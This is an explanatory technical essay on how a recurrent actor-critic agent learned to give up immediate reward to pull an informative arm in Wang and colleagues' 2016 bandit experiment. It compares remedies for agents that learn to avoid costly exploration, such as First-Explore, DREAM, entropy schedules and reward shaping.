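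The second agent's failure matters when choosing an information-seeking baseline for the 2016 task. To save computation, Lu and colleagues replaced the information in the formula with the variance of the predicted outcomes, which measures how widely they are spread. Arm 11's payouts range from 0.1 to 1.0 and have a variance of only 0.0825, while an ordinary arm's payout has a variance of 1.44. Arm 11 then scores about 240 and an ordinary arm 9, so this version would search and earn 11.0. If the agent instead predicted a one-hot code of the payout, the scores would be about 22 and 72, and it would pull arm 11. A baseline called "information-directed sampling" can therefore fail on this task just because of how its designer represented the reward.

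Lu and colleagues also found a flaw in the rule itself. Once an agent is certain of an optimal action in its current state, that action has zero expected regret, and the agent won't accept any regret there to gain information, even if the information would help it elsewhere. When they changed the chain so that the revealing state could never hold the reward, their best agent stopped one step short of that state. Adding a small constant to the squared regret fixed the problem. The 11-armed task doesn't trigger this failure, because at the start no arm is certain to be the best.

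In all of this work, the designers built the search for information into the rule for choosing actions. They defined what counted as information and wrote a formula that weighed it against reward. Wang and colleagues trained their agent on reward alone, so it had to learn through practice that the information was worth having. They still contributed a good deal by choosing a task with such reliable information, but the agent's first pull is interesting mainly because they did not specify that information has value.

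## Training the recurrent agent

Wang and colleagues gave their agent no formula for the value of information, so it had to learn to start with arm 11 by training on reward. They used advantage actor-critic, a standard method that Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues had already applied to Atari games, simulated car racing and 3D mazes in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). For most of the practical details, they followed *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), by Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues. Expected returns, probabilities and episode counts without a named source are calculations from the published payoffs and settings.

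### The network and its inputs

The network is an LSTM (short for "long short-term memory"), a common type of recurrent network, with 48 units. Each unit has a cell, which holds one number from step to step, and three gates, which take values between 0 and 1. With x for the input, c for the cells and h for the hidden state, the update is

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b), \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

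The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell value is kept, the input gate i how much new material is added, and the output gate o how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. The network computes all three from the current input and the previous hidden state. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues explain the benefit of gating in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (2018), which uses the same kind of agent to model that part of the brain. A plain recurrent network has to learn a very precise mapping just to copy information from one step to the next, whereas an LSTM keeps information by default. Duan and colleagues instead used a GRU as the recurrent unit and TRPO as the training algorithm.

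At each pull the network receives its last action, its last reward and the number of the current pull. If the reward code has eleven slots and the pull number is a single value, the network has 23 inputs and about 14,400 weights, very few even for 2016. It outputs a probability for each of the eleven arms and a value estimate, V, which is its prediction of the discounted reward still to come in the episode.

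The last action shows the network whether a reward of 1 came from an ordinary arm or from arm 11. It also lets the network keep choosing the target arm, since a reward of 5 doesn't identify the arm that produced it.

With these inputs, the task requires much less memory than it seems to. The informed plan consists of three rules: on pull 1, choose arm 11; if arm 11 has just paid k/10, choose arm k; if the last arm paid 5, choose it again. No rule depends on anything before the last pull, so a network with no memory of its own could carry out the plan perfectly if it received the same inputs. Wang and colleagues don't report training such a network. This control would be easy to run, and until someone runs it, the experiment is weak evidence that the agent can retain information over time.

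### Return, advantage and loss

"Actor-critic" refers to the two outputs. The actor is the set of probabilities from which the agent draws its pulls, and the critic is the value estimate. Training begins with the return, the discounted reward from a given pull to the end of the episode:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{5-t} r_5$$

In Mnih and colleagues' version of the algorithm, the agent acts for a limited number of steps and then updates its weights. If the game is still going, they use the critic's estimate in place of future rewards, and if it has ended, they set that part of the return to zero. Wang and colleagues process five steps at a time, which is the entire episode in this experiment. Every return therefore consists only of rewards the agent received, so a bad value estimate can't distort it.

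The advantage is the return minus what the critic predicted, $A_t = R_t - V(h_t)$. It is positive when things went better than expected. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, adds three terms for each pull:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{5} \Big[ -A_t \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) \;+\; \tfrac{\beta_v}{2}\big(R_t - V(h_t)\big)^2 \;-\; \beta_e\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) \Big]$$

The policy term makes a pull more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Training treats the advantage in this term as a fixed number, so the critic can't reduce the term by changing its prediction. The value term moves the critic's prediction towards the return. Its factor of one half is a convention, and Mnih and colleagues leave it out, which doubles the value term's effective weight.

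The last term rewards randomness in the agent's choices. H is the entropy of the eleven probabilities, which is zero when the agent is certain to pull one arm and has a maximum of ln 11, about 2.4, when all arms are equally likely. Mnih and colleagues found that including this term improved exploration by discouraging the agent from settling too early on a poor fixed policy.

After the episode, the training program works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, tracing the effects back through all five steps, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Wang and colleagues don't name the optimizer, the rule that sets the size of these adjustments. Both papers they followed and the team's 2018 paper used RMSProp, which scales the change in each weight according to the recent size of its gradients.

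### The published settings

The settings for this experiment come from the settings table in the 2016 paper. The neighbouring columns here give the settings for the Atari runs and the 2018 paper's defaults for comparison.

| Setting | Wang and colleagues, 2016, informative arm | Mnih and colleagues, Atari | Wang and colleagues, 2018, defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | Sampled from 0.0001 to 0.01, falling to 0 | 0.0007 |
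| Discount factor | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Steps per update | 5 | 5 | 100 to 300 |
| Value weight β_v | 0.05 | None stated | 0.05 |
| Entropy weight β_e | 1.0, falling to 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Parallel threads | 1 | 16 | 1 in most simulations |

A thread is a copy of the agent that plays its own games but shares its weights with the other copies. Mnih and colleagues ran many threads at once because successive experiences in a single game are similar, which tends to destabilize training. This is less of a problem when the experimenter redraws the bandit every five pulls, so one thread is a reasonable choice.

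The most unusual setting is the entropy weight, which starts a hundred times higher than in the Atari runs and at least a thousand times higher than in the runs of Mirowski and colleagues, who sampled it between 0.0001 and 0.001.

### From the later pulls back to the first

At the start of training, the agent pulls arms roughly at random. Each pull earns 1.32 on average, and an episode's discounted return averages 4.45. Suppose the target is arm 2, the critic has already learned these averages, and the agent pulls arms 11, 2, 6, 2 and 9.

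| Pull | Arm | Reward | Return | Value estimate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.2 | 7.81 | 4.45 | +3.36 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 9.51 | 3.90 | +5.61 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5.64 | 3.23 | +2.41 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 5.80 | 2.38 | +3.42 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.32 | −0.32 |

The returns are easiest to compute starting from the last pull. The fifth pull's return is just its own reward, 1. The fourth pull's is 5 plus 0.8 times 1, which is 5.8, the third's is 1 plus 0.8 times 5.8, and so on back to the first. After discounting, the 5 from the fourth pull adds 2.56 to the first pull's return, far more than the 0.2 that arm 11 paid. The first pull has a large positive advantage, so the update makes the agent more likely to pull arm 11 first.

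The same update also makes arm 6 more likely as a third pull, although pulling it did nothing to produce the lucky reward of 5 that followed. This credit assignment is crude, and only averaging over many episodes separates the useful pulls from those that happened to occur near a reward.

On average, though, early training makes the agent less likely to open with arm 11. While the later pulls are random, opening with arm 11 returns an average of 3.67, and opening with an ordinary arm returns 4.52. The average advantages are −0.77 and +0.08, respectively. The lucky episode in the table is an exception. If nothing else changed, the agent would learn to avoid arm 11.

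What changes is the pull that comes after it. Whenever arm 11 has just paid 0.2, pulling arm 2 earns 5 and pulling another ordinary arm earns 1, so the policy term steadily strengthens the link between that payout and that arm. It does so even while opening with arm 11 is still a losing choice. As the links strengthen, the return on the first pull rises. If the agent follows the payout on a fraction p of its later pulls and pulls at random otherwise, opening with arm 11 returns on average

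$$3.67 + 8.68\,p$$

This overtakes 4.52 when p is about 0.10. The agent needs to act on the information only one time in ten before the average update begins to favour getting it. When it always acts on it, the five pulls contribute

$$0.55 + 4.00 + 3.20 + 2.56 + 2.05 = 12.36$$

to the first pull's return, and the payout of arm 11 itself is less than a twentieth of the total.

The threshold can rise during training because the agent is also learning to do without arm 11. Repeating an arm that has just given a reward of 5 is a simple rule that helps in every episode. An agent that searches the ordinary arms efficiently earns 6.81 after discounting. Opening with arm 11 is better than this only if the agent uses the information in arm 11's reward in at least about a quarter of episodes and searches in the rest. The order in which the agent learns these skills therefore matters, and in some runs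 it may settle on never trying arm 11.

Once the agent reliably uses arm 11's payout, training strongly reinforces pulling that arm first. If the agent opens with arm 11 in one episode out of eleven and searches in the others, the average advantage of arm 11 on the first pull is about +5. As the opening becomes routine, the critic's value estimate rises to 12.36 and the average advantage falls to zero, so training no longer reinforces the choice.

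### Why the early randomness matters

All of this depends on the agent pulling arm 11 often enough to learn what its payouts mean. Under random play, the agent pulls arm 11 and then immediately pulls the target arm indicated by the payout only about once in 30 episodes. Since arm 11 has ten possible payouts, each pairing of payout and target occurs only about once in 300 episodes.

The entropy term keeps the agent trying arm 11, which gives it chances to learn what the arm's payouts mean. If the later pulls stay random, the policy and entropy terms balance when the probability of each opening pull is proportional to $e^{Q/\beta_e}$, where Q is the pull's average return and $\beta_e$ is the entropy weight. Arm 11 returns 0.85 less than an ordinary arm at this stage. With an entropy weight of 1.0, it is $e^{-0.85}$, or 0.43, times as likely to be chosen as each ordinary arm, so the agent still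 opens with it in about one episode in 24. With a weight of 0.01, the ratio is $e^{-85}$, so in practice the agent never opens with it. The policy takes time to reach this balance, and a network could learn the meaning of the payouts before then. The higher weight largely removes the need to learn it that quickly.

Even at its full weight of 1.0, the entropy bonus does not overwhelm the rewards, because they are large. Once the network has learned to identify the target from the informative arm's payout, the gap between rewards of 5 and 1 is enough for it to pull the target about 85% of the time at that weight. Lowering the weight to zero during training removes the remaining randomness.

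Anyone rebuilding the experiment from a later recipe could easily lose this. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) lists the same 48 units, learning rate, discount and value weight for its own bandit task, but an entropy weight of 0.001. (It also lists a starting value of zero for every weight. Taken literally, that would leave the network able to adjust only the biases of its output layer.)

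Clipping rewards at 1 without scaling them first would also ruin this task, because the target would appear to pay the same as the nine other ordinary arms and the agent would have no reason to look for it. In an early set of runs, Mirowski and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.3 or 0.5 and then clipped them at 1 before computing the updates, but they later dropped both steps. Wang and colleagues don't mention scaling or clipping.

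### Other choices that made the task easier

The one-hot reward code gives each payout its own set of weights. If the network received the reward as a plain number, as Kuo and colleagues' agents did, it would have to divide one continuous scale into ten regions. *Meta-Learning Bandit Policies by Gradient Ascent* (2020) also treats rewards as categories, with separate learned vectors for rewards of 0 and 1. It uses a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks, to help train its LSTM.

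The payouts also contain no noise, and with five pulls per episode, the return for the first pull includes only four later rewards. Episodes in the team's first experiment had 100 pulls, so the effect of any single choice was much harder to separate from everything that followed.

The entropy term treats all eleven arms alike, and the one-hot code makes a payout easier to read without changing its value, so neither favours arm 11. The informed plan already earned a higher reward, and these choices made it easier to find in training. They also limit how far the result generalises, because an agent outside the laboratory would rarely get its information as a noiseless label in its own slot.

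### The published outcome

The paper reports the result in one figure and a few sentences. The trained agent pulled arm 11 first in each episode, then used what it had learned to choose the target deterministically on every later pull. Wang and colleagues call this the optimal long-run strategy, and the payoffs support that claim. An agent that always follows it averages 20.55 per episode.

That average is an inference from the behaviour they describe, since neither the text nor the caption gives a score. The paper has no appendix, and its main text leaves out several other details for this experiment that it supplies elsewhere:

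| Detail | Two independent arms | Informative arm | Visual version of Harlow's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 20,000 | Not given | 100,000 |
| Runs | 100 hyperparameter settings | Not given | 100 random seeds |
| Share of runs that succeeded | Not given | Not given | 43% or 26%, depending on the network |
| Test episodes | 300 | Not given | Not given |

In the section on the two independent arms, Wang and colleagues write that "for all figures" they plotted the average of the top 5 runs out of 100 randomly sampled settings of the learning rate and discount. They chose the top 5 on half of the test episodes and plotted the results from the other half, which guards against picking runs that were merely lucky in testing. It isn't clear that this rule covers the informative-arm experiment, because the learning rate and discount are fixed there and the caption refers to "the trained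 agent" in the singular.

If the rule does apply, even a fairly unreliable method could produce a flawless figure. Suppose only one run in ten learned to use arm 11. A set of 100 runs would still include at least five successes about 98% of the time, and the top 5 would then look perfect. Selecting the best runs was common practice. Mnih and colleagues averaged the best 5 of 50 in their Atari comparison, and Mirowski and colleagues the best 5 of 64. But both papers also include plots of the scores of all their runs, which show how many did badly, while there is no such plot for the informative arm.

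The Harlow experiment in the same paper is a reason to take this seriously. Wang and colleagues did report the spread across runs for that experiment, and even with the best hyperparameters, only 43% of runs reached top performance with the better network and 26% with the simpler one. That task uses images and much longer episodes, so its failure rate doesn't apply to a five-pull bandit, but the experiment shows that the team could describe a task as learned when most runs had not learned it.

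The missing number of training episodes is the biggest practical obstacle to rebuilding the experiment. If Wang and colleagues used 20,000, as they did with the two independent arms, the agent made only 100,000 pulls in training. Matching the 2 million pulls of the two-armed experiment would take 400,000 episodes. Under random play, each pairing of a payout with its target would come up about 66 times in the shorter run and 1,300 times in the longer one. The number of episodes also sets the entropy schedule, because the entropy weight falls from 1.0 to 0.0 "over the course of training". If the run is too short, the incentive for random choices would fade before the agent has learned to use the information from arm 11.

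In one simulation from the 2018 paper, the entropy weight fell linearly from 1 to 0 over 40,000 episodes of 200 pulls each. Another simulation, with five trials per episode, ran for 100,000 episodes. A sensible rebuild would start in that range, try several training lengths with the entropy schedule scaled to match, and report the first pull and total reward for every random seed.

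## When training teaches the agent to avoid the costly pull

A replication of the 2016 experiment with many random seeds should produce some agents that never pull arm 11. Norman and Clune argue that such failures aren't only due to chance, because when exploring means giving up reward, training on total reward can teach an agent not to explore, and longer training then doesn't help. Their evidence comes from other tasks, so its relevance to arm 11 depends on how similar those tasks are to the 2016 experiment. Thresholds and expected totals without a named source are again calculated from the published payoffs.

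### How avoidance sustains itself

The argument needs a task with two properties. The best policy must give up immediate reward to explore, and exploring must pay off only if the agent then exploits reliably, going back often enough to the good things it found. In such a task, training can go wrong in four steps:

1. The network starts with random weights and can't yet exploit what it finds.
2. Exploring therefore lowers its total reward.
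3. Training makes exploratory pulls rarer.
4. The agent now has few chances to learn to exploit, so exploring continues to lower its reward.

Avoiding this pull is a local optimum, meaning that no small change to the policy improves it, although a very different policy earns more. Exploring slightly more loses reward, and getting better at exploiting doesn't help when the agent has found nothing to exploit.

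Norman and Clune's ten-armed bandit, with its one sure arm, has both properties. Each of the other nine arms has an average payout drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its payouts vary around that average. In the harder version, the sure arm pays 0.5, so an agent that always pulls it earns 50 over 100 pulls. An agent that knew the best arm from the start would earn about 149. In the easier version, the sure arm pays 0.

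| Method | Sure arm pays 0.5 | Sure arm pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First-Explore (Norman and Clune's own method) | 127.7 | 128.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 |

Norman and Clune trained RL² five times on the harder version. Four of the five agents pulled only the sure arm and earned exactly 50. The mean was 56.1, so the fifth must have earned about 80. An agent can therefore partly escape the trap, but five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

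Thompson sampling does well on the sure-arm bandit, where any uncertain arm might turn out to be the best, but fails on the 11-armed task, where arm 11 is never the best. RL² does the reverse.

The comparison was reasonably fair to RL². Norman and Clune searched for good RL² settings separately for each version of the bandit, which they didn't do for First-Explore. They also trained each RL² run on the harder version for about 40 hours, compared with 20 for First-Explore. First-Explore uses a different network and training rule, but those differences can't explain why RL² earned half as much when the sure arm's reward rose from 0 to 0.5.

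Two of the paper's claims are weaker than they look. The first is that RL² fails however long it trains, but the paper shows this in a grid world. On the bandit, RL² was still improving after 10 hours, which is why those runs were extended. The paper also reports p-values below 0.00001 for every comparison. With five runs per method, the smallest p-value its test can give is about 0.008, so the reported values must be based on individual test environments rather than training runs. The difference on the bandit is large enough to remain significant when training runs are counted instead.

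The same pattern appeared in two larger tasks. In the dark grid of treasures and traps, First-Explore averaged 2.0 over ten rounds, while RL² averaged 0.2 and rarely moved. In mazes where most goals carry a penalty, RL² learned to spin on the spot and scored exactly 0 in all five runs. First-Explore scored 0.47 in the mazes, where perfect play would score at most 0.64.

### Exploration can fail even when it is free

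The reward lost by exploring is only part of the problem. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied a bandit in which exploring loses no reward. The agent acts twice, first to explore and then to exploit. One first action reveals which task the agent is facing, and the others reveal nothing. On the second turn, one action earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and the rewarded action depends on the task. Only the second turn counts towards the score. This bandit is close to the 11-armed task without the loss of 0.85 for exploring.

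Liu and colleagues call the difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem. The agent can't tell that the revealing action is useful until it knows how to use what the action reveals, and it can't learn that without taking the action. They compared their own method, DREAM, with a version of RL² that keeps a table of Q-values, which are running estimates of the reward that follows each action. In the table, a first action is worth as much as the best second action that follows it:

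$$\hat{Q}^{\text{explore}}(a) \leftarrow \max_{a'} \hat{Q}^{\text{exploit}}(\tau_a, a')$$

Here τ_a is what the agent has observed after first action a. Early in training, the agent has not learned which second action suits which task, so the revealing action gets a low value. The agent takes the action with the highest value except in a small fraction ε of cases, when it acts at random. With A actions, it therefore takes the revealing action only about once in A/ε attempts. Learning is slow until the revealing action has the highest value, and then it speeds up.

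The revealing action starts at a disadvantage because it splits the agent's experience across one table row per task, and the agent must learn each row separately. After an uninformative action, every attempt updates the same row, and any fixed guess is right one time in A. Arm 11 splits experience in the same way, since the agent must learn which target each of the ten payouts indicates.

DREAM avoids this problem by giving the agent a number that identifies the task during training. The value of a first action then depends on how well a decoder can identify the task from what the agent saw. The estimate of that value becomes accurate quickly because it doesn't depend on how well the agent exploits.

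Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about the difference. It covers a longer version in which exploring and exploiting each take H actions, and only one sequence of H actions reveals the task. With M for the number of tasks, the expected number of samples before the agent reliably prefers the revealing sequence is

$$O\!\left(A^{H}\log A^{H}\right)\ \text{for DREAM}, \qquad \Omega\!\left(A^{2H}\,M\,\log A^{H}\right)\ \text{for RL}^2$$

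The O marks an upper limit on how fast the number of samples grows, and the Ω marks a lower limit, so RL² needs more samples by a factor on the order of A^H times M. With ten actions, ten tasks and H = 1, that factor is about 100.

The proof counts the attempts RL² needs before it has, for every task, taken the revealing action and then given the right response. With ten actions and ten tasks, random play produces this pair for a given task once in 1,000 attempts, and producing it for all ten takes about 2,900 attempts on average, while DREAM needs a few dozen.

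The theorem assumes that the agent always acts at random, so it measures only how slowly the values form, not the avoidance that comes from acting on bad values. In simulations with 1,000 seeds, Liu and colleagues confirmed the gap as the number of actions grew, and found that less random behaviour made DREAM learn faster and RL² learn slower. Tabular RL² eventually learns to make the costly pull, so this failure is less severe than that of an agent that permanently settles on the sure arm.

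In Liu and colleagues' larger tasks, agents with neural networks did get stuck. In one task, a grid world with a map showing where each coloured bus goes, DREAM learned to read the map in its exploring round. E-RL², a 2018 variant of RL² that leaves the reward from the exploring round out of the training objective, earned no more after a million steps than an agent that doesn't explore at all. The experiment was small, with three seeds per method, but it shows that leaving out that reward doesn't guarantee success.

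An agent may never learn to pull arm 11 because doing so gives up reward, or because it never learned what the payouts mean. The version of the task that adds 0.85 to each of arm 11's payouts helps distinguish these explanations because pulling the arm no longer gives up reward. If agents still ignore arm 11 in this version, the lost reward was not the main obstacle.

### Why the 2016 agent could escape

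Wang and colleagues' agent succeeded even though they trained it on total reward, on a task with both of the properties that Norman and Clune describe. One way to see why is to ask how reliably an agent must use the information to gain more reward than it gave up to get it.

Suppose the agent pulls arm 11 first. On each of the four remaining pulls, it then chooses the target with probability q and one of the other ordinary arms otherwise. Its expected total is

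$$0.55 + 4\,(1 + 4q) = 4.55 + 16q$$

Five random pulls of ordinary arms earn 7.0, so opening with arm 11 is better once q exceeds about 15%. With the 2016 discount of 0.8, the threshold is 19%. An agent that picks ordinary arms at random already hits the target 10% of the time, so a small improvement is enough. (The earlier figure of one time in ten, in the account of training, counted only deliberate use of the payout. If the agent picks ordinary arms at random the rest of the time, it also hits the target by luck on another 9% of pulls, which makes 19%.)

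Skilled search earns 11.0. To match that, an agent that pulls arm 11 first needs a probability q of about 40% of using the payout to find the target arm. The required q is lower if the agent searches sensibly whenever it fails to use the payout.

Now take the sure-arm bandit. Let the agent try each of the nine uncertain arms once, which earns nothing on average. For the other 91 pulls, it chooses the best of the nine with probability q and one of the other eight otherwise. The best of nine such arms averages 1.485 and the other eight average −0.186, so the expected total is

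$$91\,\big[1.485\,q - 0.186\,(1-q)\big] \approx 152q - 16.9$$

This exceeds the 50 from the sure arm only if q is above 44%. Noise makes the best arm harder to identify and raises that threshold to about 50%.

| Task | Alternative to exploring | Reliability needed | Reliability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11-armed task | Random ordinary arms | 15% (19% with discount) | 10% |
| 11-armed task | Skilled search | 40% | 10% |
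| Sure-arm bandit | Always the sure arm | 44%, or about half with noise | 11% |

The last two thresholds are similar, but the agent faces them at different points in training. Pulling the sure arm takes no skill, so an agent can learn it almost at once and faces the high threshold from then on. Searching the ordinary arms efficiently takes longer to learn, so the agent has time to discover what arm 11's payouts mean while the threshold is still low.

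An agent that explores poorly also loses more reward in the sure-arm bandit. In the informative-arm bandit, an agent that pulls arm 11 and then picks ordinary arms at random loses 0.85 only once, because its later pulls still average 1.4, the same as if it had never pulled arm 11. In the sure-arm bandit, an unskilled agent loses half a point on average every time it pulls an uncertain arm.

A single test loses little reward there. If an agent has settled on the sure arm and tries one uncertain arm on its first pull, it loses 0.5 on average. Ignoring noise, the uncertain arm is better than the sure one 31% of the time. If the agent returns to it only in those cases, it gains about 0.2 per return, averaged over all cases, so three returns are enough to make up for the test, and 99 pulls remain. But returning in the other cases loses about 0.7 per return on the same basis. To gain reward overall,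 the agent must be more than three and a half times as likely to return to a better arm as to a worse one, whereas an untrained network is about equally likely to return to either.

An agent can fail to learn to explore even when the threshold is low. Norman and Clune also tried easier versions of the treasure grid, with milder traps. In the easiest, exploring is worthwhile if the agent makes more than one successful return out of a possible nine, a threshold of just 11%, but RL² still averaged only 0.4, against 4.4 for First-Explore. Returning to a treasure means retracing a route through a dark grid, which an untrained agent rarely does by accident, so even 11% may be far above chance. The gap between the threshold and what the agent already does by luck matters more than the threshold itself. On the 11-armed task, that gap is about five to nine percentage points at the start of training.

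### Agents that begin by exploring too much

When training discourages exploration, it doesn't always do so at the wrong moment. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) trained recurrent agents with advantage actor-critic, the algorithm the 2016 team used, on a bandit with two arms and ten pulls. One arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Across ten seeds, the agents tried both arms too often at first and gradually learned to do so less.

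The two findings are compatible. In both cases the agent starts out pulling arms at random, which looks like heavy exploring. On Lidayan and colleagues' bandit, the two arms look the same at first, so the first pull gives up no reward, and the agent can learn a lot about both arms from one pull. It mainly has to learn to stay with a rewarding arm, so reducing its exploration is the right correction. In the sure-arm bandit, the same kind of pressure reduces exploration before the agent has learned why exploring is useful.

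A falling rate of exploration during training isn't a warning sign in itself, because even a good agent on the 11-armed task ends up trying fewer different arms per episode than a random one. The useful measures are how often the agent pulls arm 11 first and how often it pulls the target arm next.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Rentschler and Roberts (2025) challenge Norman and Clune's conclusion most directly in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They argue that exploration can emerge from reward alone if tasks repeat, the agent has a memory and training takes long-term rewards into account. On a three-armed bandit, their agent scored 0.70 and Thompson sampling scored 0.61, on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1. Their agent did barely better than random play when each bandit lasted only one pull on average, or when the agent's memory was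 very short.

The researchers were surprised that the agent still explored on the bandit when they removed the incentive to plan beyond the current pull. They attribute this to something like Thompson sampling, in which the agent's choices vary more when it has little experience. This kind of exploration wouldn't lead an agent to arm 11, because it favours arms that might themselves give high rewards.

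Their experiments also leave out the trap, since none of their arms offers a sure, above-average reward. More importantly, they trained the agent on recorded data from uniformly random actions, so learning to avoid exploration could not reduce the exploratory data it trained on. That rules out the third step of Norman and Clune's mechanism. The result shows that reward is a sufficient objective when something else guarantees varied data, but not that an agent gathering its own data would keep exploring.

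Random data may itself be a remedy, because on the 11-armed task it would include pulls of arm 11 at a constant rate, however poor the agent's early estimates were. It wouldn't make learning fast, because RL² is slow even under the random actions that Liu and colleagues' theorem assumes.

Hoppmann and Scholz write that experiments have shown RL² to be Bayes-optimal on simple bandits, and that the optimal strategy is a fixed point of training. Training stops if it reaches that strategy, but it can also stop at others, such as always pulling the sure arm in the sure-arm bandit. The review also lists robot-control benchmarks on which RL² improved slightly and then almost stopped learning. Those tasks don't isolate the effect of giving up reward to gain information, so they are weak evidence about this failure.

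Whether scale solves the problem is unknown. Norman and Clune mention AdA, a DeepMind agent that adapts quickly to new tasks in a very large simulated world. Its developers noted that it always maximized the reward of the current attempt rather than the total over several attempts. This may be because AdA fell into the trap, or because its tasks rarely required sacrificing immediate reward. Norman and Clune did not investigate the cause.

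### Comparing the remedies

First-Explore trains two policies that share most of a network. The exploring policy gathers experience, and the exploiting policy uses it to earn as much as it can in one attempt. Training rewards the exploring policy only when the exploiting policy then does better than before, so it doesn't penalize a low payout on an exploratory pull. After training, the experimenter tests different numbers of exploratory pulls and keeps the number with the highest total reward.

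Norman and Clune acknowledge that the exploring policy looks only one step ahead and may miss plans in which one discovery makes another possible. That limitation doesn't matter on the 11-armed task, where one exploratory pull would be enough. They also warn that a policy that ignores penalties while exploring could be dangerous outside a simulation.

Giving the agent task labels during training, as DREAM does, means that learning to explore no longer depends on how well the agent exploits early in training. Labels suit the 11-armed task because it has only ten versions, and the target's number is a natural label for each. Norman and Clune object that labels are of little use when every training task is unique, as in their bandit with a continuous range of payouts. Labels are also not enough on their own, since Liu and colleagues tested another method, IMPORT, which uses labels but still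 trains exploring and exploiting together, and it got stuck on the map task just as E-RL² did.

A related approach trains agents only to find the correct answer. In *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025) train one network to identify the answer and another to choose what to try. (This is Alessio Russo, not the Russo of information-directed sampling.) The first network learns from the true answers during training, and its confidence provides the reward for the second. Their agents learned to find and follow "magic" arms that reveal the best arm. Because payouts don't count towards the score, the agents never had to weigh information against lost payouts.

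A simpler method is to ignore the reward from exploratory steps. If training ignored the reward from the first pull of the 11-armed task, the reliability needed to favour arm 11 would drop from 15% to 10%, the level of chance. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) offers this as an option for language-model agents that make several attempts at a search question, though by default it counts the reward from every attempt. However, the experimenter has to decide in advance which steps are exploratory, and the agent may still fail to learn what the information means, as the E-RL² result on the map task shows.

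If the weight of an entropy bonus falls to zero during training, as it did in the 2016 run, the agent ends up training on the original objective. The weight also has to suit the size of the rewards. On the sure-arm bandit, with a weight of 1.0, even an agent that knew every arm's average would choose the best arm only about 30% of the time. With a weight of 0.3, that agent would choose the best arm nearly 80% of the time, and an agent that knew only the sure arm's payout would still spend over 60% of its pulls on the uncertain arms. The 2016 schedule would pass through weights around 0.3, so running it on the sure-arm bandit would be an informative test that takes little compute.

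A bonus that fades doesn't always work. Norman and Clune also tested HyperX, which adds a reward for novelty and reduces it to zero over training. On the treasure grid, its agents moved around while the bonus lasted, then learned to stay mostly still. When the run was ten times longer, the same decline happened more slowly.

Shaping adds artificial rewards that guide training. Lidayan and colleagues prove that such rewards are certain to leave the optimal strategy unchanged only if they have the form

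$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

where h is the history so far, γ is the discount factor and φ, the potential, is any score for a history. Over an episode, the terms cancel and leave a constant, so the agent can't profit by collecting artificial rewards for their own sake.

The researchers set the potential on their two-armed bandit to the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm gave a reward first. With this potential, agents learned faster and still reached the best strategy. When the researchers gave the same count directly as a bonus, the agents kept pulling that arm even if it was the worse one, and never reached the best result. Under random play, the worse arm is the first to give a reward in one episode out of ten.

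For the 11-armed task, a natural potential would be a positive number once the agent has pulled arm 11 and zero before that. With the 2016 settings, though, it would do very little. Each update there uses the actual rewards through to the end of the episode. If the potential returns to zero at the end, shaping changes the return from pull t to

$$R'_t = R_t - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

The amount subtracted depends only on what happened before the pull, so it is the same whichever arm the agent chooses. It is zero on the first pull. Shaping can help when the update relies on the critic's estimate of later rewards, because that estimate may be badly wrong early in training.

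The choice of remedy also affects what a success would show about the agent:

| Remedy | Main requirement | Does the price of arm 11 affect the final policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies (First-Explore) | A test of how many exploratory pulls to make | Only through that test |
| Task labels (DREAM) | A reusable label for each training task | No, exploration aims only at information |
| Ignoring exploratory rewards (E-RL²) | A fixed number of exploratory steps | No |
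| Entropy bonus that falls to zero | A suitable starting weight and schedule | Yes |
| Potential-based shaping | A useful potential and an update that relies on the critic | Yes |
| Random training data | A training method that can learn from recorded data | Yes |

If arm 11 gave an average reward of −10, the best policy over five pulls would be never to pull it. An agent trained to explore with DREAM or E-RL² would have no incentive to avoid it, because its exploratory training ignored the loss. These methods suit someone who wants an agent that reliably finds information. To test whether reward alone can teach an agent to give up immediate reward for information, an experimenter should start with the entropy schedule, run many seeds, and count the runs that fail.

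## Judging why the agent pulls the arm

Suppose most agents in a successful rebuild of the experiment pull arm 11 first. Saying that they gave up reward to get information can mean three different things.

The most modest reading is that training made the agent more likely to open with arm 11 because episodes that opened that way earned more reward once the agent could use the payout. A stronger reading is that, when the agent chooses arm 11, something in its network compares the reward it gives up with the value of the information in the payout. The choice would then change if either of these changed. The strongest reading is that the agent has a general tendency to seek information. That tendency would also appear in other tasks, including tasks where the information is useless or worth less than the reward given up to get it.

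The 2016 experiment establishes only the modest reading. Wang and colleagues trained the agent on reward and let the entropy bonus fade to zero, and the agent learned the opening move that earns the most. It's hard to see what besides reward could have produced that move. Support for the other readings would have to come from cases that vary how much reward the agent gives up for the information or what it can use the information for, and both are fixed in this task.

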